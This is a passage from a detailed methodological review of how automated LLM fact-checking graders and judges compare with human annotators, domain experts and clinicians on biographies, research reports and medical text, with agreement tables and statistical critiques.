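The annotators' agreement with one another also suggests that their mistakes came from the evidence they used rather than from carelessness. If the 100 disputes were typical, the annotators were right about at most 77% of all facts: the 72% on which they agreed with SAFE, plus about a fifth of the remaining 28%. Two people who are each right 77% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on only about 65% of yes-or-no labels. But when two annotators labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. Most of their mistakes must therefore have been shared, as we'd expect if both were searching an encyclopedia that didn't contain the answer.

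SAFE may still have been better than the annotators, but the comparison can't separate skill at checking facts from access to evidence. SAFE does cost less, though how much less depends on the setup. Zhao and colleagues put its cost at $0.49 per answer, with almost 29 minutes of running time.

### People with access to the web

Zhao and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by letting annotators use the whole internet. Three trained annotators each labelled the same 786 facts from 18 biographies. SAFE agreed with 84.5% of the majority labels, while FActScore's grader, which uses only Wikipedia, agreed with 70.0%.

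SAFE's agreement was higher than the 72% that Wei and colleagues found, which is consistent with different evidence having caused many of the disputes. But the higher agreement could also be because the biographies came from different models, or because a majority vote of three people is usually more accurate than one person's label. Agreement also depends on the mix of labels. The annotators' kappa of 0.77 and their number of unanimous verdicts imply that about 76% of their labels were "supported", so a program that marked every fact as supported would have matched them about 76% of the time, more often than FActScore's grader did.

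Zhao and colleagues' own grader, BAFE, had the highest agreement, at 89.3%. It first checks each fact against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the fact. They suggest that a full page gives better context than snippets and that SAFE's repeated searches mostly add noise. BAFE's design is lenient, because a false claim that fails the first check can still pass the second, and claims that pass the first are never rechecked. The agreement figure doesn't show how often false claims pass this way.

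Relying on search snippets handicaps SAFE more on technical claims, and its accuracy is low on long research reports. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI research, in which a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cited a real paper, but according to that paper the answers should not change over time. A search result can easily confirm that the paper exists without showing the passage that contradicts the claim.

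Fan and colleagues built an automated judge that opens the cited pages and PDFs and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has done five rounds. To test it, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took them about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed, with the graders compared against the students' consensus.

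| Comparison | Whether the cited source is real and correctly described | Whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 and student 2 | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three graders did well at the simpler task of finding the source. But each agreed with the students less often than the students agreed with each other on whether the source supports the claim. The sample is too small to rank the graders reliably, because the gap between the top two is only about four claims. Still, the result gives no reason to think that SAFE would outperform people who have time to read the papers.

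### Sharing the evidence or the verdict

Giving people the grader's own search results removes the difference in evidence, but a misleading snippet could then mislead both the person and the grader. For *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators checked scientific claims against a survey paper and the web snippets retrieved by VeriScore, another search-based grader. VeriScore agreed with them on 69% of labels, with a kappa of 0.27, better than the other grader in the study. The researchers warn that the shared snippets may explain this advantage.

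Showing people the verdict itself weakens the check further. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools such as web search, three annotators saw an LLM judge's verdict on every claim in 100 responses and marked whether they agreed. Two of them endorsed more than 99% of the verdicts. The third endorsed 92.1%, but after kappa-style correction, this annotator's agreement with the other two was close to chance. The paper calls the exercise a limited check and doesn't treat it as evidence that the judge was nearly perfect. Some of the endorsement may be anchoring, as with the labels shown to raters in TREC.

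### OpenAI's check of its GPT-5 grader

In August 2025, OpenAI validated the grader for its GPT-5 system card against human raters who worked independently. The raters agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, and OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the grader tends to correctly identify more errors than people do.

The system card doesn't report the sample size, who the raters were, what evidence they used or how long they had. It also doesn't report who inspected the disagreements, how many they inspected, or whether they knew which verdict came from the grader. Wei and colleagues reported a split of 76 to 19, whereas the system card's "tends to" could describe a similar result or a much narrower one.

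Without the two-by-two table, the 75% agreement is also hard to interpret. If the grader and the raters each marked half of the claims as false, kappa would be 0.50, but if each marked a fifth as false, it would be only 0.22. They can't both have rarely found errors, because they disagreed on a quarter of the claims. If there were only two labels, at least one side must have marked an eighth or more of the claims as false.

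OpenAI used the grader to report that GPT-5's main model made 26% fewer factual errors per claim than GPT-4o, and that its reasoning model made 65% fewer than o3. An imperfect grader can still support such comparisons if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models. Suppose that 10% of an older model's claims and 5% of a newer one's are false. A grader that catches every error but flags 5% of true claims would flag 14.5% of the older model's claims and 9.75% of the newer one's, so the error rate would appear to fall by 33% instead of 50%. But if the newer model's errors were harder to spot, and the grader caught 90% of the old errors and 60% of the new ones with no false alarms, the error rate would appear to fall by 67%. Readers could tell these cases apart if OpenAI published the grader's accuracy for each model separately.

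The validation also covers only the card's grader for real ChatGPT conversations. For prompts from LongFact (the question set published with SAFE) and FActScore, OpenAI used its two-step o3 grader and reports no human check of it.

### Errors that the grader never extracts

Because OpenAI's raters saw only extracted claims, they could check the grader's verdicts on those claims but not whether it had missed any. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, four of them false. The grader extracts 16 claims, including two of the false ones, and judges all 16 correctly. Careful raters will agree with every verdict, but the measured error rate will be 12.5% (2 in 16) when the true rate is 20% (4 in 20), and half the errors will be missed. More raters or better ones would not help, because they would not see the other four claims either.

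Such omissions are probably systematic. A splitter can easily handle a date or a job title, but it may skip an implied cause, a misleading comparison or a claim spread over several sentences. Some graders are also designed to leave claims out. Fan and colleagues instruct their legal grader to extract only statements that cite a legal authority, so an invented rule without a citation is never counted. They also instruct it to record "no hallucination" when a technical problem prevents it from opening the source.

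People have to start from the full answer to find claims that a model failed to extract. The two students in the *HalluHard* study did this by extracting claims themselves before judging them. Annotators in the FActScore study could edit InstructGPT's list of facts, and they split facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Editing a list is better than working from a fixed one, but people who begin with a model's list may still overlook what it left out.

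Even people who start from the full text may list different claims, because they disagree about which ones deserve checking. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, annotators decided whether each claim was scientific enough to check. For arts and humanities, their kappa was 0.17 on this question and 0.06 on whether the claims were factual. For such subjects, a validation should probably report missed claims and wrong verdicts separately, since a single agreement figure would mix the two.

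### Later system cards

OpenAI's more recent system cards contain less about the accuracy of its factuality graders. The hallucination section of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports results on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors but doesn't compare the grader with people. The corresponding section for GPT-6 Astra, published that September, states that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but has no such comparison either.

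The 2025 validation only weakly supports these results, because the newer tests use conversations chosen for being prone to hallucinations, and the models' remaining errors may be of a different kind. According to the Astra card's section on safety tests, graders and datasets change over time, which makes scores from different cards hard to compare.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes simulating the model's use in ChatGPT and counting several kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts. It writes that the grader for fabricated facts "is known to have lower precision" but gives no figure. Fabricated facts were also very rare in the simulation, so false alarms could account for a large share of the flags.

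Both cards also report how often the new model repeats the specific error a user had flagged. This measure avoids part of the extraction problem, because a person has already picked out the claim and the grader only has to look for it in the new answer. But it covers only errors that users noticed and reported, and users can be wrong too.

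## Experts checking long research reports

Deep research systems are AI agents that search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. A report can contain hundreds of claims about specialist literature, so researchers in the field seem the natural choice to check it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, gave experts reports on their own specialties and hid claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. That figure rose to 90.9% after they considered objections from three successive AI agents.

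The study is unusual because its known-answer items can expose errors that experts and agents both miss. But the mix of items makes the 60.8% figure harder to interpret than it looks, and the experts could reconsider their verdicts only with an agent's help.

### The experts and their reports

The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the relevant area. They earned about $30 an hour on average and knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Huang and colleagues preferred current students because more senior researchers in their pilot were often less attentive to fine detail.

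Each expert wrote six research questions. Three deep research systems (OpenAI's, Google's and an open-source one) each answered two of them. From each system's two reports, the expert chose the one that seemed easier to verify with confidence. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five experts at three reports each.

Only one expert checked each report, so the study has no figure for how often two experts agree. In the pilot, a researcher who trained language models by reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, although both topics concern language models. Second annotators from a neighbouring specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without necessarily improving accuracy.

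The experts labelled about 40 sentences per report. The researchers favoured sentences that were central to the report's argument or that an AI agent suspected of being wrong, so error rates in the sample are probably higher than in whole reports. The experts judged factuality against the wider scientific literature and failed a sentence if even one detail was unsupported. One expert rejected a sentence that correctly listed the question sets used to test a research agent but described them all as "multi-hop", meaning that each question requires several linked facts. Most questions in one of the sets, Natural Questions, require only a single fact.

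### How the researchers made the known-answer items

Of the 621 sentences in the test set, 143 had known answers. Huang and colleagues made most of these by altering real sentences from the reports, using a list of mistakes they had seen deep research systems make. They published three examples:

| Stage of research | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Credits a 2025 paper with a finding about mobile resistance genes and a 2012 paper with one about less mobile genes | Swaps the two papers |
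| Analysing evidence | Puts antibiotic resistance genes in farm soil at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells | Puts them at one per 300 cells |
| Generalising | Lists persistence as one of several factors associated with language learners' listening scores | Calls persistence the primary factor |

This method takes little work because the researchers only have to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong, rather than search the literature to find out whether an untouched sentence is right.

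For the true items, the researchers chose narrow claims with a citation, such as a specific statistic. A language model checked that the cited source supported each claim, and a person then confirmed it. After the main study, the researchers showed the experts all the known-answer items and explained how they had made them. The experts accepted all but one of the answers (99.3%).

### What the 60.8% measures

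The researchers aimed for four planted errors per true claim and ended up with 120 planted errors and 23 true claims. A judge who rejected every item unread would have scored 84%, far higher than the experts. At the planned ratio, that judge would have scored 80%.

The experts' 60.8% accuracy therefore mostly measures how many planted errors they caught. They were right on 87 of the 143 items, but Huang and colleagues don't give separate scores for true and false items. If the experts accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, a recall of 53%. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87, a recall of 73%. So they missed between 33 and 56 planted errors.

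Missing so many is a poor result for specialists who chose their own reports and knew about the hidden tests. Their error rate on ordinary sentences could still be well below 40%, because without the planted errors, only 27% of the test sentences were unsupported. An expert who accepted 95% of the supported sentences and caught 55% of the unsupported ones would label about 84% of that mix correctly.

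The experts also had limited time. Building the whole benchmark, including another 323 sentences that the researchers' team labelled, took a little over 400 expert-hours. Even if all 400 hours had gone into the test set, the experts would have had only about 25 minutes per sentence on the first pass. The researchers say a difficult claim can take hours to check. An expert can easily miss a swapped citation without opening both papers, and one who already knows that both findings are real may see no reason to open either.

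### Experts as auditors

Huang and colleagues then changed the experts' job to reviewing disputed labels, in a procedure they call audit-then-score. An AI agent checks every sentence in the benchmark and, wherever its verdict differs from the current label, submits its evidence and reasoning. An expert compares this with the reasons recorded for the current label and accepts the change only if the agent's case is stronger. The researchers update the labels before scoring the agent.

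The experts who wrote the first labels also audited them. They knew that both their own verdicts and the agents' contained mistakes, but not how accurate each agent was. The study ran three audit rounds with progressively stronger agents. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose tool that can delegate web searches. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own grader, which summarises the papers it finds and then runs follow-up queries about details the summaries left out.

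| Round | Agent | Sentences needing expert work | Share of expert time | Known-answer items correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | none | 621 | 65.5% | 87 of 143 (60.8%) |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents, GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 115 of 143 (80.4%) |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 122 of 143 (85.3%) |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 130 of 143 (90.9%) |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the first labelling. In the first audit, checking a sentence took a little over half as long as labelling one initially, and in the other two it took about 30% as long. A plausible reason, given in Amazon Science's article about the project, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, is that an auditor can compare two existing arguments, whereas an expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict.

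Reviewing only some of the disputes saved work but modestly lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues replayed the audits as if experts had reviewed only a random share of the disputes in each round. The final score was 89.5% when they reviewed three quarters of the disputes, 85.3% with half, and 76.2% with a quarter, which was lower than the score from a single full audit.

Like the initial 60.8%, the final accuracy of 90.9% doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. If all 13 remaining mistakes were missed planted errors, the experts' recall rose to 89%. If all 13 were false alarms, the experts caught every planted error but rejected more than half of the 23 true claims.

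### When experts changed their verdicts

For the first audit, Huang and colleagues published how often the expert and the agent were right before the audit and how often the expert was right afterwards. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Items | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 (83%) |
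| Right | Right | 64 | 64 (100%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 (0%) |

When the agent had a correct verdict that the expert had missed, the expert adopted it 80% of the time. Experts who had been right kept their own verdict 83% of the time when the agent was wrong. They did more than defer to the agent, which was right on 104 items. Accepting its verdict every time would have given 73% accuracy, and the experts achieved 80%.

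The experts settled 51 of the 63 disputes correctly, but part of this success may have come from the objections making them more willing to reject sentences, rather than from weighing the evidence well. Rejecting a sentence that contains a planted error is always correct. If planted errors were as common among the disputes as among all the items, an expert who rejected every disputed sentence would have settled about 53 correctly. A set with as many true claims as false ones would have helped distinguish good judgment from a greater willingness to reject.

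The experts never corrected a mistake that they and the agent had both made, but they had almost no opportunity to, because only disagreements went to audit. If both had accepted a planted error, the expert didn't look at it again. This result therefore doesn't show whether the experts could have corrected these mistakes.

The expert and the agent were both right or both wrong on 80 items. They were both wrong on 16 of these, or one in five, which is a measure of their shared blind spot. Without known answers, nearly all of these mistakes would have looked like confirmed labels, as in the FDA's example of two medical tests.

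Unlike in those tests, the expert and the agent shared no more mistakes than chance would produce. The expert was wrong on 56 items and the agent on 39, so independent mistakes would have coincided on about 15. The blind spot was large because both judges made many mistakes, and the agent could help so much because most of its mistakes differed from the expert's. The two may well share more mistakes on natural errors, because a misleading abstract can fool the system that writes the report, the agent that checks it and a hurried expert, whereas a planted error usually contradicts a source that any of them could find.

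A new agent can catch some of the mistakes the previous one missed. Only 13 labels were still wrong after the third audit, so the experts must have corrected at least three of the 16 shared mistakes after a different agent disputed them. Huang and colleagues plan to let agents do most future audits and have experts recheck the labels after more than 5% of them change. If those agents are built on similar models, they could keep agreeing on the same wrong labels.

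### The agent's help or a second look?

Experts in the study did better after an audit, but the audit could have helped for several reasons. The experts spent more time on the disputed sentences and knew that someone had challenged their verdict. They also saw the agent's evidence and its conclusion. No group of experts rechecked the same sentences without an agent, so the study can't show how much each factor contributed.

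The steady improvement over three rounds could have come from the agents, which became stronger each round, or from the experts, who looked at the reports again each time and knew them better. Extra human attention can help, as it did when the two readers in the study by Nahum and colleagues discussed their labels and caught errors that one of them had missed.

At least part of the benefit must have come from the agent, because its objections directed the experts to sentences they were more likely to have misjudged. The 63 disputes in the first audit contained 40 of the experts' 56 mistakes, while 63 items chosen at random would have contained only about 25. Rechecking the disputed items would therefore have been more productive than rechecking random ones even if the agent had given no reasons.

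It is less clear whether the agent's reasons helped beyond that. Agents that audited each other on the known-answer items also did better than either agent alone, which suggests that combining two sets of evidence helps. But these agents had a second attempt at each item.

A controlled version would randomly divide the disputed sentences into three groups. Experts would get only a request to look again for the first group, the agent's evidence without its verdict for the second, and the full argument for the third. Each group should also include some undisputed sentences, so that experts don't take a request to recheck as a sign that the label is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments closer to this design. They compare fact-checkers with and without an AI assistant and vary the form of assistance.

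In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants labelled medical images in one session without AI and in another where they answered both before and after seeing the AI's output. Their answers before seeing it were 60.4% correct, the same as in the session without AI, so the different workflow had no effect by itself. With AI, accuracy rose to 65.3%. The gain also depended on the labels used for scoring. On the 27 images that were unambiguous under independent labels, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%.

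No agent could influence the labels on DeepFact's known-answer items, so the rise from 60.8% to 90.9% is a real improvement on those items, whatever caused it. The labels on the other 478 sentences are less secure, because a persuasive but mistaken agent could have changed some of them. Experts could also have anchored to the agent's verdict, just as TREC's raters might have anchored to the labels they were shown.

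### How the graders scored

Huang and colleagues used the audited labels to compare several graders on all 621 sentences. They merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into one "unsupported" label. The last column below is an estimate from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Grader | Model | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
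| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 80% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 25% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 77% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | about 80% |

SAFE, the grader that checks short claims against search snippets, caught about as many unsupported sentences as DeepFact-Eval. It did worse because it also rejected three in five supported ones. Accepting every sentence would have given an accuracy of about 60%, slightly higher than SAFE's. GPT-Researcher, a deep research tool adapted for checking, accepted almost everything, including most of the errors.

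SAFE struggled with technical claims partly because it relied on snippets. The scoring rule also worked against it, because the researchers counted a sentence as rejected if SAFE rejected any fact in it. If a grader correctly accepts 85% of true facts and its mistakes are independent, it would accept only 44% of true sentences that contain five facts.

DeepFact-Eval had an advantage over SAFE and GPT-Researcher because two versions of it had helped to shape the labels. When it disagreed with a label, it could give reasons for changing it. When it made the same mistake as the current label, nobody reviewed the sentence. The size of this advantage is unknown, but it probably doesn't account for the whole gap. SmolAgents also had an audit round and scored only 68.8%, and none of the other graders beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer items, whose answers could not change.

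Reading whole papers is also expensive. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost an estimated $1.16 per sentence, or several hundred dollars for a report with several hundred claims. Checking ten related sentences together cut the cost to $0.21 per sentence, with 76.3% accuracy.

A separate test on ExpertQA, an older set of AI answers to experts' questions, avoided some of the circularity. Huang and colleagues chose 200 sentences originally labeled "definitely correct" or "definitely incorrect", and DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of the labels. Fourteen of the disputed sentences contained nothing to verify, such as advice to narrow down a question, so the researchers set them aside. They gave 30 of the other 76 to experts who saw neither the label nor the grader's verdict, and the experts agreed with the grader on 28.

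Compared with an open audit, this is better evidence that confident first labels can be wrong, because the experts had no verdict to follow. But the experts could use AI tools, which may make some of the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval, and nobody rechecked the 110 sentences where the grader and the original label agreed.

### Disputes without a known answer

Experts may defer more readily when a question is partly a matter of judgement. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked five experts, mostly computer scientists, to mark the paragraphs in AI-written reports that didn't help to answer the question. The experts then reviewed paragraphs on which an LLM judge had disagreed with them, and could see the judge's reasons. They kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the judge's verdict or accepted it as a reasonable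 alternative.

When experts disagreed with the judge, their response depended on how well they knew the subject. They switched to the judge's verdict more often on questions they had chosen from a list as being near their field, and more often treated the difference as a matter of opinion on questions they had written about their own research. DeepFact's experts also worked on their own questions, which may have helped them resist wrong verdicts. Less specialised auditors might do worse. But judgements of relevance have no known correct answer, so Hwang and colleagues couldn't determine whether the experts who switched had corrected a mistake or made one.

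Exaggerated conclusions, which are common in research reports, raise a similar difficulty. One report in DeepFact called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. The annotator found reviews that praised it but none that showed it was better than the alternatives, and labelled the sentence "inconclusive". Another expert might reasonably have called the sentence an opinion and left it unlabelled.

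Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how far reports' conclusions go beyond their cited evidence, on a scale from 1 to 5. One agent searched a report's cited documents for evidence that supported a conclusion, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An LLM judge then rated the conclusion against the combined evidence. In every combination of seven research systems and four question sets, the judge gave at least 22% of conclusions a score of 3 or more, which the researchers treat as materially misleading. The systems included models released in 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

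Two annotators rated 73 of these conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The judge gave the same score as one of the annotators 56% of the time, about as often as the other annotator did. But that annotator confirmed only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or higher, so the true rate of misleading conclusions is uncertain.

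DeepFact's planted overstatements are much clearer errors than a conclusion that is somewhat too strong for a mixed body of evidence. Changing "one of several factors" to "the primary factor" contradicts a specific study, so the researchers could set the correct answer in advance. They could not have done that for the subtler kind of error, and the experts' 90.9% accuracy may not extend to it.

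## Clinicians and automated judges on medical text

Someone who reads a chatbot's mostly correct medical answer once may not notice that it contains a wrong dose. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured how often people miss such errors in answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Individual annotators caught only about a fifth of the errors that later reviewers confirmed. GPT-5, used as a judge, caught 71% to 80% of them but missed many that people had found.

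### Pooling two incomplete lists

Cecil and Freedman collected 541 answers and split them into sections at line breaks. Twenty annotators, a mix of medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers, marked the sections that contained an error. GPT-5 then checked the same sections. In all, 834 sections went to adjudication:

| | GPT-5 flagged | GPT-5 did not flag |
|---|---|---|
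| At least one annotator flagged | 203 | 207 |
| No annotator flagged | 389 | 35 |

The 35 sections that nobody flagged come from answers in which the researchers had told the chatbot to insert an error.

The researchers hired two groups of adjudicators online: general practitioners, and people who had passed a skills test in fact-checking. Each group reviewed all 834 sections. The doctors relied on what they knew, while the fact-checkers had to look for published evidence. The doctors found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. The doctors found errors in more than 300 of the 389 sections that only GPT-5 had flagged, and in more than 120 of the 207 that only people had flagged.

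Suppose a chatbot makes 100 statements about asthma, 20 of them false. A nurse finds 8 of the false statements and an LLM judge finds 12, with 5 in common. The nurse alone would report an error rate of 8%, and the judge 12%. Together they found 8 + 12 − 5 = 15 errors, so the measured rate rises to 15%, although the chatbot's answers haven't changed. That is still below the true rate of 20%, because both missed the other 5 false statements.

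The combined list also includes both graders' false alarms. If the nurse flags one correct statement and the judge flags four others, the list has 20 entries. The total happens to equal the true number of errors, but a quarter of the entries are wrong, so someone has to review the list before using it.

In the study, 23% of the sections were flagged by at least one annotator, but annotators who saw the same section agreed that it contained an error in only six cases. After Cecil and Freedman added GPT-5's flags and applied the doctors' verdicts, the error rate was about 40%. About a quarter of the answers came from GPT-4.1 under instructions to insert an error, and the rest came from two smaller open models, so this rate isn't an estimate for current chatbots.

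An incomplete list of errors also makes a good detector look bad. In the invented example, 12 of the judge's 16 flags were correct, a precision of 75%. Against the nurse's list alone, its precision would be only 31%. The effect was far larger in the study, where GPT-5's precision was 2% when only the annotators' unanimous labels counted and 90% after adjudication.

### How much the adjudicators confirmed

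The adjudicators often disagreed. Two doctors reviewed the same section in 114 cases and gave the same verdict in 92 (81%). But they found errors in nearly everything they saw, so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of sections, and pairs of one doctor and one fact-checker agreed on 73%.

The review procedure probably inflated the number of confirmed errors. The doctors first judged each section without seeing the earlier reviewers' comments, and found an error 65% of the time. They then read the comments, and any doctor who had not yet found an error judged the section again, which raised the total to 85%. But doctors were asked to give this second verdict "assuming the comments are correct", so it doesn't independently confirm the comments. Counting only the errors reported before doctors read the comments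 would lower the overall error rate from 40% to roughly 31%. Even that may be slightly high, because doctors could go back and change their first answers.

Some of the errors that the annotators apparently missed were also outside their instructions. Cecil and Freedman told the annotators they didn't need to verify references, but told the doctors to count a non-existent publication as a minor error. Comments about citations appeared on about a fifth of the sections in which adjudicators found errors. Still, the doctors rated 35% of the sections as containing a major error before they read any comments, so different definitions can't fully explain the annotators' low recall.

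Measured against the doctors' verdicts, the medical professionals had the lowest recall, at 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The comparison is rough because the three groups saw different sections. The researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, whereas the professionals could rely on memory.

GPT-5's recall is probably also too high, because its own flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. When Cecil and Freedman reran it, the new outputs had a typical recall of 67% against the doctors' verdicts, compared with 71% for the original. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had contributed nothing to the list, had a recall of 59%. Nobody reviewed the roughly 900 sections that both GPT-5 and the annotators had accepted, so errors they all missed would lower all these figures.

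Other medical test sets may have similar gaps. Cecil and Freedman also ran GPT-5 on MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health in which experts had marked errors. Doctors reviewed 124 sections where GPT-5 and the original labels disagreed. They confirmed 51 of the 65 errors that only GPT-5 reported and 32 of the 59 that only the original experts marked. Some of the new errors, such as how a cheese was classified, hardly mattered to patients. Others could cause harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that samples the fluid around a fetus.

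### Checking text against the patient's record

A judge of general medical advice has to know medicine or search for evidence. When the text is about one patient, the hospital's notes can serve as the source. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks summaries of hospital stays against those notes.

VeriFact uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to split the summary into sentences or short claims. It splits the notes in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database. For each claim, it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions. The model then labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts. In one summary, a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". According to the nursing notes, staff had inserted the breathing tube for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the claim "not supported".

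To test the system, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients, each with a summary by the patient's clinician and another by Llama. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians per statement. The majority label served as the reference, and further physicians settled three-way splits. These are the results for the summaries that Llama wrote:

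| | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

VeriFact may well be about as good as one clinician at this task, but the study doesn't show that it is better. The paper's abstract suggests that it exceeds the average clinician, comparing its 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5%. But VeriFact's figure is its agreement with the clinicians' majority on sentences, while the clinicians' figure is their agreement with one another on short claims. It is easier to agree with a majority than with another individual. If the clinicians' figures are averages over pairs, and we treat the labels as yes-or-no, each clinician would match the majority on about 92% of sentences and 94% of short claims. VeriFact would then be level with the clinicians on sentences and behind them on claims. This calculation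 favours the clinicians somewhat, because each one's vote helps to decide the majority.

The clinicians agreed far less about unsupported statements. Where at least one of them had marked a short claim in Llama's summaries "not supported", average agreement was 34.0%. Selecting claims this way guarantees a lower figure, because it excludes claims that all the clinicians accepted. Even so, 34% is almost exactly what we would see if the three clinicians had split two to one on every claim. All three must rarely have agreed that a claim was unsupported, and the high overall agreement comes mostly from claims that were clearly supported.

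VeriFact also depends on complete and accurate notes. On summaries written by clinicians, it matched the reference on only 79.2% of short claims, even when the two negative labels counted as one. Those clinicians had spoken to patients and read notes from other wards that weren't in the database, so a true statement could lack support. And because VeriFact checks a summary only against the record, it will accept one that repeats a mistaken diagnosis from an old note.

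Croxford and colleagues tested LLM judges on a wider set of nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. They used 160 summaries of patient records for development and 40 for testing. The review *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians, where 1 means the numerical scores agree perfectly. The median difference between the judge's and clinicians' scores was zero. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

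Those are good results, but a single figure for all nine attributes doesn't show how well the judge scored accuracy. A judge could score organisation correctly every time and still miss an invented diagnosis.

### Explicit criteria

A narrower task produced the highest kappa among these medical studies. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) evaluated an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery at the Mayo Clinic. They analysed 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians independently classified each exchange and discussed any disagreement, with a third joining when necessary.

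The judge followed the physicians' classification scheme as a decision tree. It first checked whether the assistant should answer the question. If so, it assessed the answer, and if not, it assessed whether the assistant had properly declined. The judge also received worked examples and the hospital's approved guidance. Its kappa with the physicians was 0.852 across the four possible outcomes.

| Physicians | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect |
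|---|---|---|
| Correct | 878 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 35 | 322 |

The judge therefore caught 90% of the responses that the physicians had rejected, and 87% of the responses it flagged were ones they had rejected. But besides false statements, "incorrect" included incomplete answers, failures to find the relevant guidance, and needless advice to call emergency services. A judge can recognise many of these without knowing any medicine. The results don't separate them from hallucinations, so recall on hallucinations alone could be higher or lower than 90%.

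Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the assistant and the judge, which could lead it to accept its own mistakes. Any such mistakes that the physicians noticed would be among the 35 responses they rejected and the judge passed. Collaco and colleagues instead examined the 50 responses that the physicians had accepted and the judge had rejected. The judge rejected half of these for not being specific enough, for example about timing, and another ten for giving generic emergency advice. They attribute these cases to a stricter judge, but nobody reviewed them again to see whether the physicians had been too lenient.

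Detailed rules don't always help automated judges. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on German hospital documents. Adding definitions to the prompt from the codebook used to train the human raters moved every model's scores further from the experts' on five-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and succinctness. But in a separate task, finding serious errors in patient letters, the extra rules raised recall for four of the six models.

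Pakull and colleagues suggest that the definitions interfered with the meanings the models had already learned for words such as "accurate". The type of decision may also matter, because a judge can look for a serious error that a rule describes, but a longer definition of "succinct" may not help it decide whether to score a summary 3 or 4.

### Accuracy, completeness and empathy

Agreement between judges can differ sharply from one quality of an answer to another. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, had a senior ophthalmologist and a resident rate 640 AI answers to questions posted under YouTube videos about eye problems. The automated grader was a panel of two LLMs, with a third to break ties, and it had a reference answer for each question. The table gives the kappa for each pair of judges.

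| | LLM panel and ophthalmologist | LLM panel and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |

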